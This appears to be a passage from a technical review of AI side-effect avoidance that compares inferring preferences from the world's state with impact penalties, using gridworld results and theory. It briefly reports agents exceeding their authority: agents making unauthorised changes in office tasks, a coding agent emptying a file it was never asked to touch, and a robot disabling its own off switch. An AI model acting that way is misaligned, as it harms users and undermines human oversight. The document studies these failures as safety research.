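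Comparing with permanent inaction solved that problem but caused another. On a second belt, a vase was about to fall, and the robot earned a reward for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, under most versions of the penalty the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Stepwise inaction removed this incentive but has its own weakness. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so a spilled coffee adds nothing to the penalty.

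Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy extend the argument about arranged states in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They call the value of the world without the robot the baseline value, and cite Shah and colleagues' paper to support the claim that past human activity has raised it. They add that people will go on improving the world after the robot arrives, and that evolution fitted some human preferences to the environment. They also define an orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has a very simple description and no connection to what people want, such as a state drawn at random at each step. They expect this to be far lower than the baseline value. The gap between the two indicates how much value a robot could destroy, and makes inaction a reasonable default.

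A penalty on change treats the present state as good without considering what makes it good, so it penalizes wanted and unwanted changes of the same size equally. RLSP is meant to infer what makes the state good, and the five gridworlds test whether this helps. The results with a known starting state were as follows.

| World | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
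|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

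### The vase and the toy train

The first world is the room in which Alice asks the robot to go to the purple door. The features are the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and a separate feature for each door. Alice has crossed to a door at the top of the room, and the vase is intact. RLSP infers from this a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot goes around the vase. Both penalties lead to the same behaviour, because breaking the vase would change one of the features and make every state with an intact vase unreachable. Only the robot with just the specified reward breaks the vase.

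RLSP also mistakenly infers a small positive weight on carpets. In the earlier example of a carpet without footprints, the observed state contained no information about the carpet because Alice would reach the far door by either route. Here, most routes to the top door cross a carpet, so Alice would be slightly more likely to end up at that door if she liked carpets.

Suppose, to simplify, that Alice could either cross the carpet to the top door or cross bare floor to an empty corner, with both routes taking two steps. If the weights are $\phi$ for the carpet and $\delta$ for the door, the probability of finding her at the door is $e^{\phi+\delta}/(1+e^{\phi+\delta})$. This depends only on the sum of the weights, so the observation can't show whether she came to reach the door or to walk on the carpet. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 splits the credit equally, giving each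 a weight of about 0.34. In the actual room, some routes to the door avoid the carpet, so the carpet gets a smaller share. Giving the carpet any credit was an error, but it did no harm there because the true reward doesn't depend on carpets.

The second world adds a toy train that runs along a fixed track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Shah and colleagues included it to test whether a method can separate the robot's effects from changes that happen anyway, as Krakovna and colleagues had suggested. This world has a feature for whether the train is broken and one for each position on the track. The specified reward still counts only the purple door, and the true reward also penalises broken vases and broken trains.

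The deviation penalty backfires in this world. When the train moves, its old position feature changes from 1 to 0 and its new one from 0 to 1, so the features are $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) away from their original values, assuming Euclidean distance. If the train breaks in its original position, only one feature changes, and the distance is 1. The robot therefore breaks the train immediately to reduce its penalty.

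Relative reachability avoids this because the train also moves in the baseline where the robot stays idle, and because breaking the train makes many states permanently unreachable. RLSP gets the same result by inferring a negative weight for broken trains, for the same reason as for broken vases. It puts no weight on any position of the train, because a preference for one position would not help explain the observed state. The robot crosses a carpet and leaves the vase and the train alone.

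So far, relative reachability has done as well as RLSP, and it needs no hand-written features. Their results differ when Alice would want the robot to change something.

### Changes that Alice wants

Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that someone has asked for coffee. If the robot is penalized for its impact, it may go out and buy a cup, because making one would affect the water and the coffee machine. The penalty discourages ordinary steps, such as using water, along with harmful ones.

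The apple world has three trees that grow apples and a basket that was empty at the start but holds two apples when the robot observes it. The specified reward is zero everywhere, although the true reward is for harvesting apples, so the robot has to infer the whole task. RLSP assigns a positive weight to apples in the basket, a negative weight to apples on trees and a small positive weight to carrying an apple. The last two weights are by-products, because every apple Alice harvested left a tree and passed through her hands, so all three features changed together. The robot harvests apples as it should, but if it could also shake them onto the ground, the negative weight on apples on trees would give it a reason to do that.

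Neither penalty could have succeeded in this world, whatever its weight, because the specified reward is zero. A penalised robot can never score above zero, and it can score zero by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar effect in later experiments that penalised the way an agent reaches its goal. Without a reward for the outcome, training produced no successes with any random seed. The paper recommends using the penalty only to shape how an agent does a task, with the outcome reward driving the learning, but a household robot often has no such reward for the things Alice forgot to mention.

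The batteries world is a subtler test because the change the robot should make, using up a battery, looks like damage. The toy train is now unbreakable but stops after ten time steps unless it gets a new battery. There were two batteries at the start, nobody replaces used ones, and one is left when the robot observes the state. The true reward is for keeping the train running and for being at the purple door. In the easy version the specified reward matches the true one, and in the hard version it covers only being at the door.

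Using the last battery is irreversible and changes a feature, so both penalties apply to it. In the easy version, a robot with either penalty still delivers the battery if the penalty weight is small enough that the reward outweighs it. In the hard version there is no such reward, so the robot does not deliver the battery and the train stops.

RLSP solves both versions. Given that one battery is gone and the train is still running, it infers that Alice likes a running train and dislikes batteries. The dislike is spurious, because a battery in this world disappears when someone uses it to run the train, so a wish to get rid of batteries explains the observed state almost as well as a wish to keep the train running. Both weights lead the robot to pick up the battery, wait at the purple door and leave only to make the delivery. If the robot could also throw batteries away, the two weights would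 lead to different behavior.

### A vase that Alice never passed

RLSP fails in a room where the vase is far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice walked to her goal from the bottom left corner, and no sensible path would have taken her near the vase. RLSP therefore infers a weight close to zero on broken vases, and the robot walks through the vase. Both penalties prevent the robot from doing this.

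An intact vase is evidence of care only to the extent that an indifferent person would have broken it. If an indifferent Alice would have left it whole with probability $q$, seeing it intact can raise the odds of any other attitude over indifference by at most a factor of $1/q$, since no probability exceeds 1. In the two-step vase room $q$ was 0.25, so the limit was 4. If an indifferent Alice had only a 1% chance of bumping into the far-away vase, the limit is 1.01, and even a perfect calculation would reveal almost nothing about her attitude. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the result in the same way, saying that the pasts in which she breaks the vase are all long detours and contribute little to the likelihood.

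The failure depends on the robot knowing where Alice began. When Shah and colleagues made the robot uncertain about her starting state, it avoided the vase. But any home will have objects that nobody had much chance to break, such as a vase on a high shelf that only the robot can reach. A penalty on change can protect these objects where the observed state can't, because the penalty doesn't depend on anyone having had the chance to break them.

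### Two sets of test worlds

Shah and colleagues built these worlds themselves to show the properties of their algorithm, including its limitations. The rooms are tiny, the robot knows their dynamics exactly, and the features are hand-coded. Relative reachability also needs the dynamics, but not the features. A penalty alone could never make a robot pick apples, so the number of successes in the table is a poor measure of which approach is better overall. The tests show that one observed state can be enough to separate a wanted change from an unwanted one, at least when the robot's model of the world is correct.

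Research on penalties has its own test worlds. Besides the two conveyor belts, Krakovna and colleagues used a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the robot can never retrieve it, while a slightly longer path pushes it somewhere recoverable. Relative reachability and AUP's measure both led the robot to take the longer path. Turner and colleagues used five worlds, including a similar one with a crate and one with an off switch. AUP produced the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with a baseline of permanent inaction and a penalty only on losses, failed two of them. The robot disabled its off switch in one and put a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the baseline and to ignoring gains, and expect relative reachability to pass all five with the same design choices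 as AUP.

RLSP was not tested in those worlds because they have no Alice. No one has been living in the room with the box, so its position is not evidence of anyone's preferences. Shah thinks RLSP would very likely fail there, but he doesn't regard this as a fault, because the method relies on people having already acted in the environment, as they have in the real world. He expects that a version of RLSP with good learned features, a rich enough world model and plenty of computing power could solve most of the same problems in a more realistic setting. For example, if people had pushed boxes around a storeroom for months without ever leaving one in a corner, the boxes' positions could be evidence that people don't want them there. This is a reasonable defence of the omission, but his prediction is untested, and each approach has its best results in worlds that suit it.

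### Whether inference can replace a penalty

In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues raise two objections to the method. One is that it isn't yet general because it relies on state features. Turner and colleagues make the related point that RLSP assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of features, while AUP does not. Shah and colleagues accept the limitation.

The other objection is that RLSP uses the state at switch-on as its baseline, so it should interfere in changing worlds, like the robot that took away the sushi. The toy train is evidence against this as a general rule. RLSP infers a reward instead of penalising distance from the observed state, and nothing in that state implied a reward for keeping the train in one place. The objection still has some force when Alice caused the state that is about to change. Suppose she has spent an hour cooking and dinner is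 on the table when the robot is switched on. RLSP assumes that her plan ended at that moment, so it may infer that she likes having food on the table, and the robot might then try to stop her eating it.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about what an impact penalty is for. Shah distinguishes three aims: preventing catastrophes, still letting the robot do what people want, and being neutral about values, meaning that the penalty works for a wide range of goals without information about which one is right. He doubts that a single penalty can achieve all three. A penalty with a small weight may allow a disaster, one with a large weight will block useful work, and he worries that one in between may do both.

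AUP's own tests illustrate the trade-off. In the world with the crate, side effects began to appear as Turner and colleagues lowered the penalty weight, and when they raised it above 1, the robot never reached its goal. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the robot does something useful. That helps if the robot becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, but in the hard version of the batteries world, no weight would work.

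RLSP gives up neutrality about values to permit changes that people want. Shah presents this as a deliberate tradeoff and says that RLSP is not a drop-in replacement for an impact penalty. It aims to prevent some bad outcomes, though not catastrophe, and to learn more about people's preferences without asking more of them. He thinks that whether a system using RLSP would avoid catastrophe depends mostly on the rest of the system. He considers the observation that the world's state contains information about preferences a more important contribution than the algorithm.

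There is a good argument for also keeping a neutral penalty, since its main purpose is to protect against the robot having learned the wrong values, and a safeguard that depends on those values will tend to fail when they are wrong. In the far-away vase test, for example, RLSP learned nothing about the vase, so its reward gave no protection, while the penalties worked as usual. A robot could combine an inferred reward with a light penalty on irreversible changes to features about which the observed state gives little information. It would still sometimes refuse to do something useful, but only where it had no evidence that anyone wanted it.

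Marklund and colleagues distinguish detrimental outcomes from catastrophic ones. An outcome is detrimental if it is worse than the baseline value, and it is more catastrophic the further it falls from there towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline value were 100 and the orthogonal value 0, a robot that left the world at 99 would have done some damage, while one that left it at 10 would have undone nine tenths of what made the world good for people. A robot that knocks over a vase is their example of harm that is hardly catastrophic. Nearly all the harm in the RLSP worlds, and in most of the gridworlds where researchers have tested penalties, is this mild, so success in them is little evidence that a method would prevent disasters.

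### Side effects in newer systems

Recent papers keep the penalties, but usually as one part of a larger design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still measures an agent's effects against stepwise inaction, for the reasons that Krakovna's and Turner's teams gave. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP-style term for caution among several objectives that take strict priority over the agent's task. This removes the need to weigh caution against the task, but it also means that no amount of success at the task can justify a less cautious policy. Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adapt the penalty to language-model agents and adjust its weight automatically as the agent makes mistakes.

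Researchers can now also measure side effects in software people use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of the problem came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. The rate was 4.1% among successful runs on unambiguous tasks. Like a penalty on change, the benchmark counts every change outside a list of permitted ones, whether or not the user would have minded.

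*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests specifically for harm. In one task, the user asks a coding agent to append one file to another, using a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent does this by emptying the file the text came from, which the user never asked it to change. Across 150 tasks, agents such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5 did what the user wanted 95% of the time, but only 37% of runs were both successful and free of the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had succeeded and caused harm, so the 37% figure does not describe ordinary use. It does show that systems much more capable than the gridworld robot can still complete an instruction while harming something the instruction didn't mention.

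## The assumed length of the past and its starting point

In the tests above, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the correct horizon and the state in which Alice began. A household robot would usually have to guess both. If it sees Alice walking out of San Francisco airport, it can infer that she took a plane. But Lindner and colleagues point out that it should imagine different flights depending on whether she started from New York or Tokyo. The horizon matters too, since no flight could have brought her from Tokyo in an hour.

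Both assumptions appear in the likelihood once the sum over pasts is grouped by starting state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T}} p(s_{-T})\; p(s_0 \mid s_{-T}, \theta, T)$$

The first factor is the robot's belief about the starting state. The second is the probability of getting from there to the observed state in exactly $T$ steps. The horizon $T$ affects the second factor by setting how many steps Alice had. It also sets how far ahead she was planning at each step, because RLSP assumes that her plan ended when the robot observed the state.

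### When the robot doesn't know where Alice began

Shah and colleagues reran their gridworld experiments with a uniform distribution over starting states, so Alice could have begun anywhere, with the objects in any arrangement.

In the room with the vase, RLSP still inferred a negative weight on broken vases, but a smaller one. Uncertainty about Alice's starting position weakens the evidence, because from many squares she would have had no chance to break the vase. Uncertainty about the vase's initial state can't explain the smaller weight, because a broken vase never mends, so an intact one must have been intact from the start.

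Suppose half the possible starts are near the vase and give Alice two chances to step on it, as in the two-step vase room, and the other half are far away and give her none. With the narrower prior used earlier, the MAP estimate is $-0.73$ if the robot knows she started near the vase, 0 if it knows she started far away, and about $-0.27$ if it doesn't know which.

The same averaging explains why the robot did not break the far-away vase this time. Under the uniform distribution, Alice might have begun at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to the black door would have broken the vase. RLSP now inferred that she minded breaking it, and the robot went around.

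The mistaken positive weight on carpets became slightly negative. In the simplified version, with one route over carpet to the door and one over bare floor to a corner, the carpet and the door each got a weight of 0.34. If she is equally likely to have started at a second place, where both routes cross bare floor, the estimates become about 0.19 for the carpet and 0.38 for the door. Her presence at the door is evidence that she likes the door wherever she started, but it is evidence about the carpet only if she started at the first place.

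In the toy train world, the weight on broken vases also shrank, while the weight on broken trains became slightly more negative. Shah and colleagues suggest that Alice had more chances to break the train in pasts where she began closer to it. The other weights hardly changed.

The weight on apples in baskets fell because the basket might have started with one or two apples (it can't have started with more, since the observed basket holds only two), in which case Alice had picked fewer. The weight was still large enough for the robot to harvest apples. The inferred dislike of batteries also weakened slightly because one might already have been missing. RLSP gave a tiny positive weight to the train running out of power. The observed state implies that someone supplied the battery two steps earlier, so if the train began with very little charge, Alice must have let it run out when she could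 have prevented it. The robot still delivered the battery in both versions.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the distribution over starting states doesn't need to be designed particularly carefully. They attribute the improvements to RLSP considering a more varied set of pasts when the start is uncertain, instead of overfitting to the few consistent with a known start. This explains the carpet result well, because the variety separated two features that had always occurred together. It is less convincing for the far-away vase. Alice did start in the corner, so the pasts that led the robot to protect the vase had not happened, and it would have inferred the same weight even if she had been indifferent to the vase.

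The second result has a better defence. If Alice has lived in the house for years, she had walked around the room many times before the starting state twenty steps ago, and the vase was still intact at that point. RLSP doesn't use this evidence because it assumes the starting state is independent of her reward. A spread of starting points is a crude substitute for those earlier walks.

Knowing too little about the starting state can also mislead the robot, because it could then explain any room by supposing that Alice began in the observed state and did nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that their later version of the algorithm could settle on this explanation, though it did not in their experiments.

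### When the robot assumes the wrong horizon

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues varied the $T$ that RLSP assumed while keeping the robot's time to act fixed. They again used a uniform distribution over starting states. When the starting state was known instead, RLSP often detected that it was incompatible with the observed state under the wrong $T$, for instance because Alice couldn't have walked that far in so few steps.

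Performance got worse when the assumed horizon was too short. One or two actions could serve many different goals, so even a robot that knew exactly which actions Alice took would remain uncertain about her reward.

Assuming too long a horizon had opposite effects on two kinds of preference. RLSP still correctly inferred what the robot should avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it. The extra confidence was unjustified, but it couldn't hurt performance in the test because the true reward did count broken vases. If Alice had only just walked in and didn't care about the vase, the same error would make the robot protect it anyway. This usually does little harm, unless the vase is in the way of something she wants done.

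For tasks, a long horizon weakens the inference. If Alice collected only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have cared about them much, because she had time to collect many more. Suppose an indifferent person puts an apple in the basket on 2% of steps and a keen picker does so on 40%. After five steps, the keen picker is about 92 times as likely as the indifferent person to have added exactly two apples. After 100 steps, the indifferent person has a 27% chance of having added exactly two, while the keen picker's chance is about one in $10^{19}$.

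Lindner and colleagues argue that the horizon $T$ matters little when the robot has no information about the starting state, so they lengthen it gradually during training. The apple example suggests that this isn't true in general. Shah and colleagues' robot didn't know the starting state either, but a basket can't start with fewer than zero apples, so two apples after 100 steps still means very little picking.

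Performance also fell in the batteries world, but for a different reason. Alice supplied the battery two steps before the robot looked, so if she had been acting for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th, leaving the train stationary for most of that time. If she wanted the train to run, she would have supplied the battery sooner, and it would have powered the train for ten steps before the robot looked instead of two. If she didn't care, she would have had little reason to supply it at all, so no reward function explains the observation well.

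Across the gridworlds, errors in $T$ lowered performance towards the level achieved with the specified reward alone. A prior centred at zero helps explain this, because weak evidence leaves the inferred weights small and the specified reward then dominates the sum. Shah and colleagues take the result to mean that RLSP does no harm even with the wrong horizon, but they caution that this may be specific to their gridworlds. People make long, multi-stage plans, and a robot that assumes too short a past would account for only part of one. It might then infer a bad reward instead of a weak one, especially if it knows little about the starting state.

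### Alice's plan does not end when the robot looks

A correct $T$ would not solve the problem of unfinished plans. Soft value iteration in RLSP begins with $V_1(s) = 0$, so the modelled Alice places no value on anything that happens after the observed state and never prepares for it.

Shah later described this as a mistake, using the example of a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of packed boxes. In the model she has no future in which to use the boxes, so the robot may conclude that she likes having them there, when they are only a means of moving. Shah saw no good reason for the assumption. The team had taken it from Maximum Causal Entropy IRL, where it is more reasonable because the observer usually watches a demonstration through to its end. They noticed the problem when the work was nearly finished, and did not redo everything because the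 existing version performed well enough.

The alternative is to let Alice plan over an infinite horizon, which Rawat and Rust call the dominant approach in both reinforcement learning and the economic models related to IRL. Since she always has the same endless future ahead of her, her policy no longer depends on the time. In the version that Gleave and Toyer give, the soft value equations lose their time subscripts and are otherwise unchanged, except that the first gains a discount factor:

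$$Q(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Alice multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number below 1, for each step she waits for it. This keeps the endless sum of rewards finite and guarantees that the equations have a unique solution.

Alice's behaviour now has one table of transition probabilities, $M_\theta(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$, which applies at every step. The likelihood becomes

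$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T}} p(s_{-T})\, \big[(M_\theta)^T\big](s_{-T}, s_0)$$

where the exponent means multiplying the table by itself $T$ times. The horizon now measures only how long Alice has been acting, while $\gamma$ determines how far ahead she looks. The algorithm needs few changes. Its forward passes stay the same, and the expected feature counts become discounted counts over an endless future:

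$$\mathcal{F}(s) = f(s) + \gamma \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}(s')$$

$$g(s,a) = f(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}(s') - \mathcal{F}(s)$$

In the original version, the observed state contributed only its own features, because $\mathcal{F}_0(s_0) = f(s_0)$, but now it also contributes the features of the states Alice could expect to follow it.

A small version of the moving example shows the difference. Alice makes one choice before the robot looks, which is whether to pack. If she packs, the boxes are in the living room for one time step, and from the next step onwards she is in her new home for good. If she doesn't, she stays where she is with a reward of 0. Let $\beta$ be her reward for each time step with boxes in the living room and $\mu$ her reward for each time step in the new home. (Every state offers the same number of actions, so the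 soft value's bonus for having options cancels out.)

In the original model, the probability that she packs is $e^{\beta}/(1+e^{\beta})$. The new home doesn't appear in it. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, the MAP estimate is 0.40 for boxes and 0 for the new home. In the infinite-horizon model with $\gamma = 0.9$, the probability is

$$p(\text{packed} \mid \beta, \mu) = \frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}, \qquad x = 0.9\beta + 8.1\mu$$

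because the boxes last for one step and the new home for all the steps after it ($0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$). The estimates are now about 0.04 for boxes and 0.37 for the new home. The robot no longer has much reason to hinder the movers.

### What the infinite horizon leaves unsolved

The correction works only if the robot's features and dynamics cover the future Alice had in mind. If no feature represents the new home, the weight on boxes is about 0.37, nearly as high as before.

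The robot also has to know $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the new home and the single step with boxes each get a weight of 0.22. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models of behaviour is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extend this kind of analysis to the size of the errors and find that very mild misspecification can make them very large. One reason is that two very different rewards can produce identical behaviour when the difference between them cancels out over time, which happens only at the right discount factor. Rewards built from a few features of the present state leave less room for such differences, so RLSP may be less sensitive than these results suggest, but a wrong $\gamma$ can still affect it, as in the example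 with boxes.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that in ordinary IRL, when demonstrations are scarce, assuming a shorter planning horizon than the expert's often gives better results. A longer horizon allows more possible policies, which makes overfitting easier. They choose the horizon by cross-validation, testing each candidate on held-back demonstrations. With only one observed state, there is nothing to hold back, and a shorter planning horizon would bring back the mistake about the boxes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers the discount factors along with the reward, but it uses several experts who share a reward and differ in how far ahead they plan.

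The robot still needs the starting distribution and the elapsed time, and the elapsed time can now matter more. In the original vase room, at $\theta = -1$, the probability of an intact vase levelled off at about 0.42, because Alice was more careful early in her plan. With an infinite horizon and $\gamma = 0.9$, she avoids the vase with the same probability, about 0.96, at every step. The vase is intact with probability 0.92 after two steps, 0.66 after ten and 0.015 after 100. The robot can therefore learn more about how strongly she feels from a long past, but an error in $T$ also distorts that estimate. If the robot can't tell how long Alice has been acting, it could sum over pasts of every length, weighting each by how likely its length is.

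## What a single state cannot reveal

A robot could not infer all of Alice's preferences from the state of a room, even if it knew the horizon, the starting state and the dynamics, and had a correct model of her. It could not infer some of them even from a complete record of her behaviour.

### What a complete record leaves open

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly what ordinary IRL cannot determine when a person plans over a finite horizon, as RLSP assumes. Take a reward that may depend on the state, the action and the time, and add a change $h$ to it. A Boltzmann-rational person behaves identically with and without the change if, and only if, at every combination of state and action that can occur,

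$$h_t(s,a) = \psi_t(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \psi_{t+1}(s')$$

for some function $\psi$ (psi) that is zero after the last step. Researchers call such a change potential shaping. Suppose $\psi$ is 1 when Alice is in the kitchen and 0 when she is anywhere else. Then $h$ pays her 1 for each step she spends in the kitchen and charges her 1 for each action that takes her there or keeps her there. Everything cancels except a payment of 1 if she started in the kitchen, and she can't change where she started.

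Many such changes are possible. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for any observed policy and any values assigned to each state at each time step, exactly one reward produces that policy with those values. In a room with 1,000 states and 20 time steps, 20,000 values can therefore be chosen freely.

This ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate note that if the model of the person is correct, IRL from a full policy finds a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. But the ambiguity can cause errors when the dynamics change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action. It fits any behaviour perfectly, but it can predict the wrong behaviour in a new environment. A household robot is always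 in a slightly new environment, because it can do things that Alice can't.

RLSP's rewards leave much less undetermined because they depend only on the state and stay the same over time. For such rewards, the theorem implies that a complete record fails to reveal a change in the weights only if Alice can't influence the total reward that the change adds. This covers things she can't affect at all and combinations of things she can only exchange for one another.

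The batteries world contains a combination of this sort. In a simplified version, Alice makes one choice, which is whether to put a battery into the toy train. If she does, the train runs and there is one battery fewer. If she doesn't, the train stops and the battery stays on the shelf. Let $\rho$ be her reward for a running train and $\beta$ her reward for each battery on the shelf. Then

$$p(\text{battery used} \mid \rho, \beta) = \frac{e^{\rho - \beta}}{1 + e^{\rho - \beta}}$$

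Alice's behavior depends only on the difference $\rho - \beta$. An Alice who loves trains ($\rho = 2$, $\beta = 0$) behaves exactly like one who dislikes batteries ($\rho = 0$, $\beta = -2$), and like one who is fond of both but fonder of trains ($\rho = 3$, $\beta = 1$). With a standard Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate divides the difference equally, at about 0.34 for the train and −0.34 for batteries. In the full version, the timing of the delivery adds a little information, and Shah and colleagues call the two preferences "nearly indistinguishable". Both lead the robot to power the train. But if Alice later sends it shopping, a robot that has learned a negative reward for batteries will have a reason not to buy any.

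To tell the two apart, the robot would need to see Alice somewhere the exchange does not hold, such as a room with a bin for unwanted batteries. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. A robot that looks once at one home does not have demonstrations from a second environment or under a second discount factor.

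### From a complete record to one state

When the robot sees only $s_0$, it loses information in two ways. It sees where Alice's behaviour led without seeing the behaviour, and it sees one outcome where a record of many outcomes would have shown how often each occurs. Examples from earlier sections show how differently these losses affect different preferences:

| Preference | Alice's full policy | Last states of unlimited identical rooms | One last state |
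|---|---|---|---|
| Vase that Alice could have broken | exact weight | exact weight | likely sign, little about size |
| Train and batteries | exact difference between the weights | exact difference | likely sign of the difference |
| Hall with the umbrella stand | exact weight on carpet | strength of the preference, but not its direction | a hint about strength |
| Carpet without footprints | exact weight | nothing | nothing |

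With more rooms, the share of intact vases would show how strongly Alice dislikes breaking them, but no number of rooms would help with the carpet.

The likelihood of one state is also a single number for each setting of the weights, so with ten features, the settings that give the state the same likelihood usually form a nine-dimensional surface. The prior determines which point on that surface the robot reports.

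### A reward for leaving everything exactly as it is

So far the reward has depended on only a few features. If the reward could be any function of the state, RLSP would probably learn the degenerate reward that Lindner and colleagues warn about, which is 1 for the observed state and 0 for every other state.

Suppose Alice chooses one of 1,000 possible arrangements of the room, half of which include a broken vase, and the vase is whole in the one she chooses. If the only feature is whether the vase is broken, no weight can give the observed arrangement a probability above 1 in 500, because the 499 other arrangements with a whole vase get the same reward. A reward of 10 for the observed arrangement alone gives it a probability of about 0.96. That is about 480 times higher, because this reward depends on every detail of the room, including the dust and the angle of the chairs.

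A prior that favours small weights doesn't prevent this. If each arrangement has its own weight with a standard Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate is 0.997 for the observed arrangement and about −0.001 for each of the others, which is almost exactly the degenerate reward. An arrangement in which a chair has moved then gets no more reward than one in which the vase is broken. Once anything has changed permanently, such as a plant growing, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

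Features prevent this solution by forcing different states to share a reward. If no feature depends on chairs, two rooms that differ only in their chairs must have the same reward, so a preference for the observed room has to be a preference about vases, carpets or doors. This protection weakens as features are added. With a feature for every square of the floor, RLSP could infer that Alice likes the square she happened to be standing on, and a feature for every state would make the degenerate reward possible again.

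Choosing the features may build in the values that the robot is supposed to learn. Shah is unsure whether features are more like facts or more like values. There seem to be natural ways of dividing up the world, which a capable AI system would probably learn for itself, but they may only seem natural because people already use them. Lindner and colleagues avoided having a designer choose the features by learning them from the environment without human labels. This removes the designer's opinion, but features that describe a room well may still leave out a difference that its owner cares about.

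A designer who writes the features by hand makes at least two value judgements. The first is what to include, because leaving something out assumes that Alice is indifferent to it, whatever the state shows. The second is the choice of units, which matters because the prior treats all the weights alike. In the two-step vase room with the narrower prior, the inferred reward for each broken vase was −0.73. If the designer had counted each broken vase as three, it would have been −1.87, just as if the prior had been three times as wide. The designer therefore chooses what might matter and roughly how much, but the state provides the evidence about whether Alice wants the vase whole or broken.

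### When the robot is wrong about the world

The dynamics are easier to defend as an input. Shah points out that they are facts about the world and don't depend on anyone's values, so a capable AI system should learn them well. Without them, a robot could do little more than look for repetition. If it saw many whole vases and no broken ones, it might protect vases, but it might also remove warning signs from cliffs, since most cliffs don't have one.

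A wrong model of the dynamics can be worse than none. In Shah's example, a robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones, but its model leaves out the fact that dust settles by itself. It therefore infers that Alice wants her vase to be dusty.

Suppose Alice chooses one of five actions. Under the true dynamics, the vase gets dusty unless she takes the one action that cleans it, so an indifferent Alice leaves it dusty 80% of the time. The robot believes that the vase stays clean unless she takes the one action that makes it dusty, so it expects an indifferent Alice to leave it dusty only 20% of the time. A dusty vase can therefore favour any other attitude over indifference by a factor of at most 1.25 under the true dynamics, but by as much as 5 under the robot's. With a standard Gaussian prior, the inferred liking for dust is 0.17 under the true dynamics and 0.67 under the robot's. The false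 dynamics make the robot more confident that Alice likes dust, and it may stop people from cleaning the vase.

Errors about what Alice can do have the same effect. If the robot thinks she can reach the top shelf when she can't, it will infer that she likes the clutter up there. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that a wrong assumption about a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic for IRL.

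### When the robot is wrong about the person

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like the room to be.

Suppose Bob chooses separately each evening what to do, and tidying is worth 2 to him, doing nothing is worth 0, and the work he has brought home is worth 5. Choosing between work and tidying, he tidies about 5% of the time, so there is a 38% chance that he hasn't tidied once in 20 evenings. A robot that doesn't know about the work thinks he was choosing between tidying and doing nothing. If tidying were worth 2 to him, the chance of 20 evenings without any would then be less than one in a billion billion. The robot will therefore conclude that Bob doesn't mind the mess, and it would be even more confident if more evenings had passed without tidying.

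A better model could include Bob's job, since he is still choosing sensibly among the options he has. It is harder to deal with a Bob who has free evenings and wants a clean room but keeps putting off the cleaning. His preferences don't lead to his behaviour in the way the model assumes, so the robot needs to know how they do lead to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly could recover both the person's reward function and their planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all biases and mistakes. They proved that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

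Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer infer the reward. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. If the reward in any reasonable account of a person is reversed, and the planner minimises it instead of maximising it, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest of all. For example, an account on which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way only has to describe the behaviour itself.

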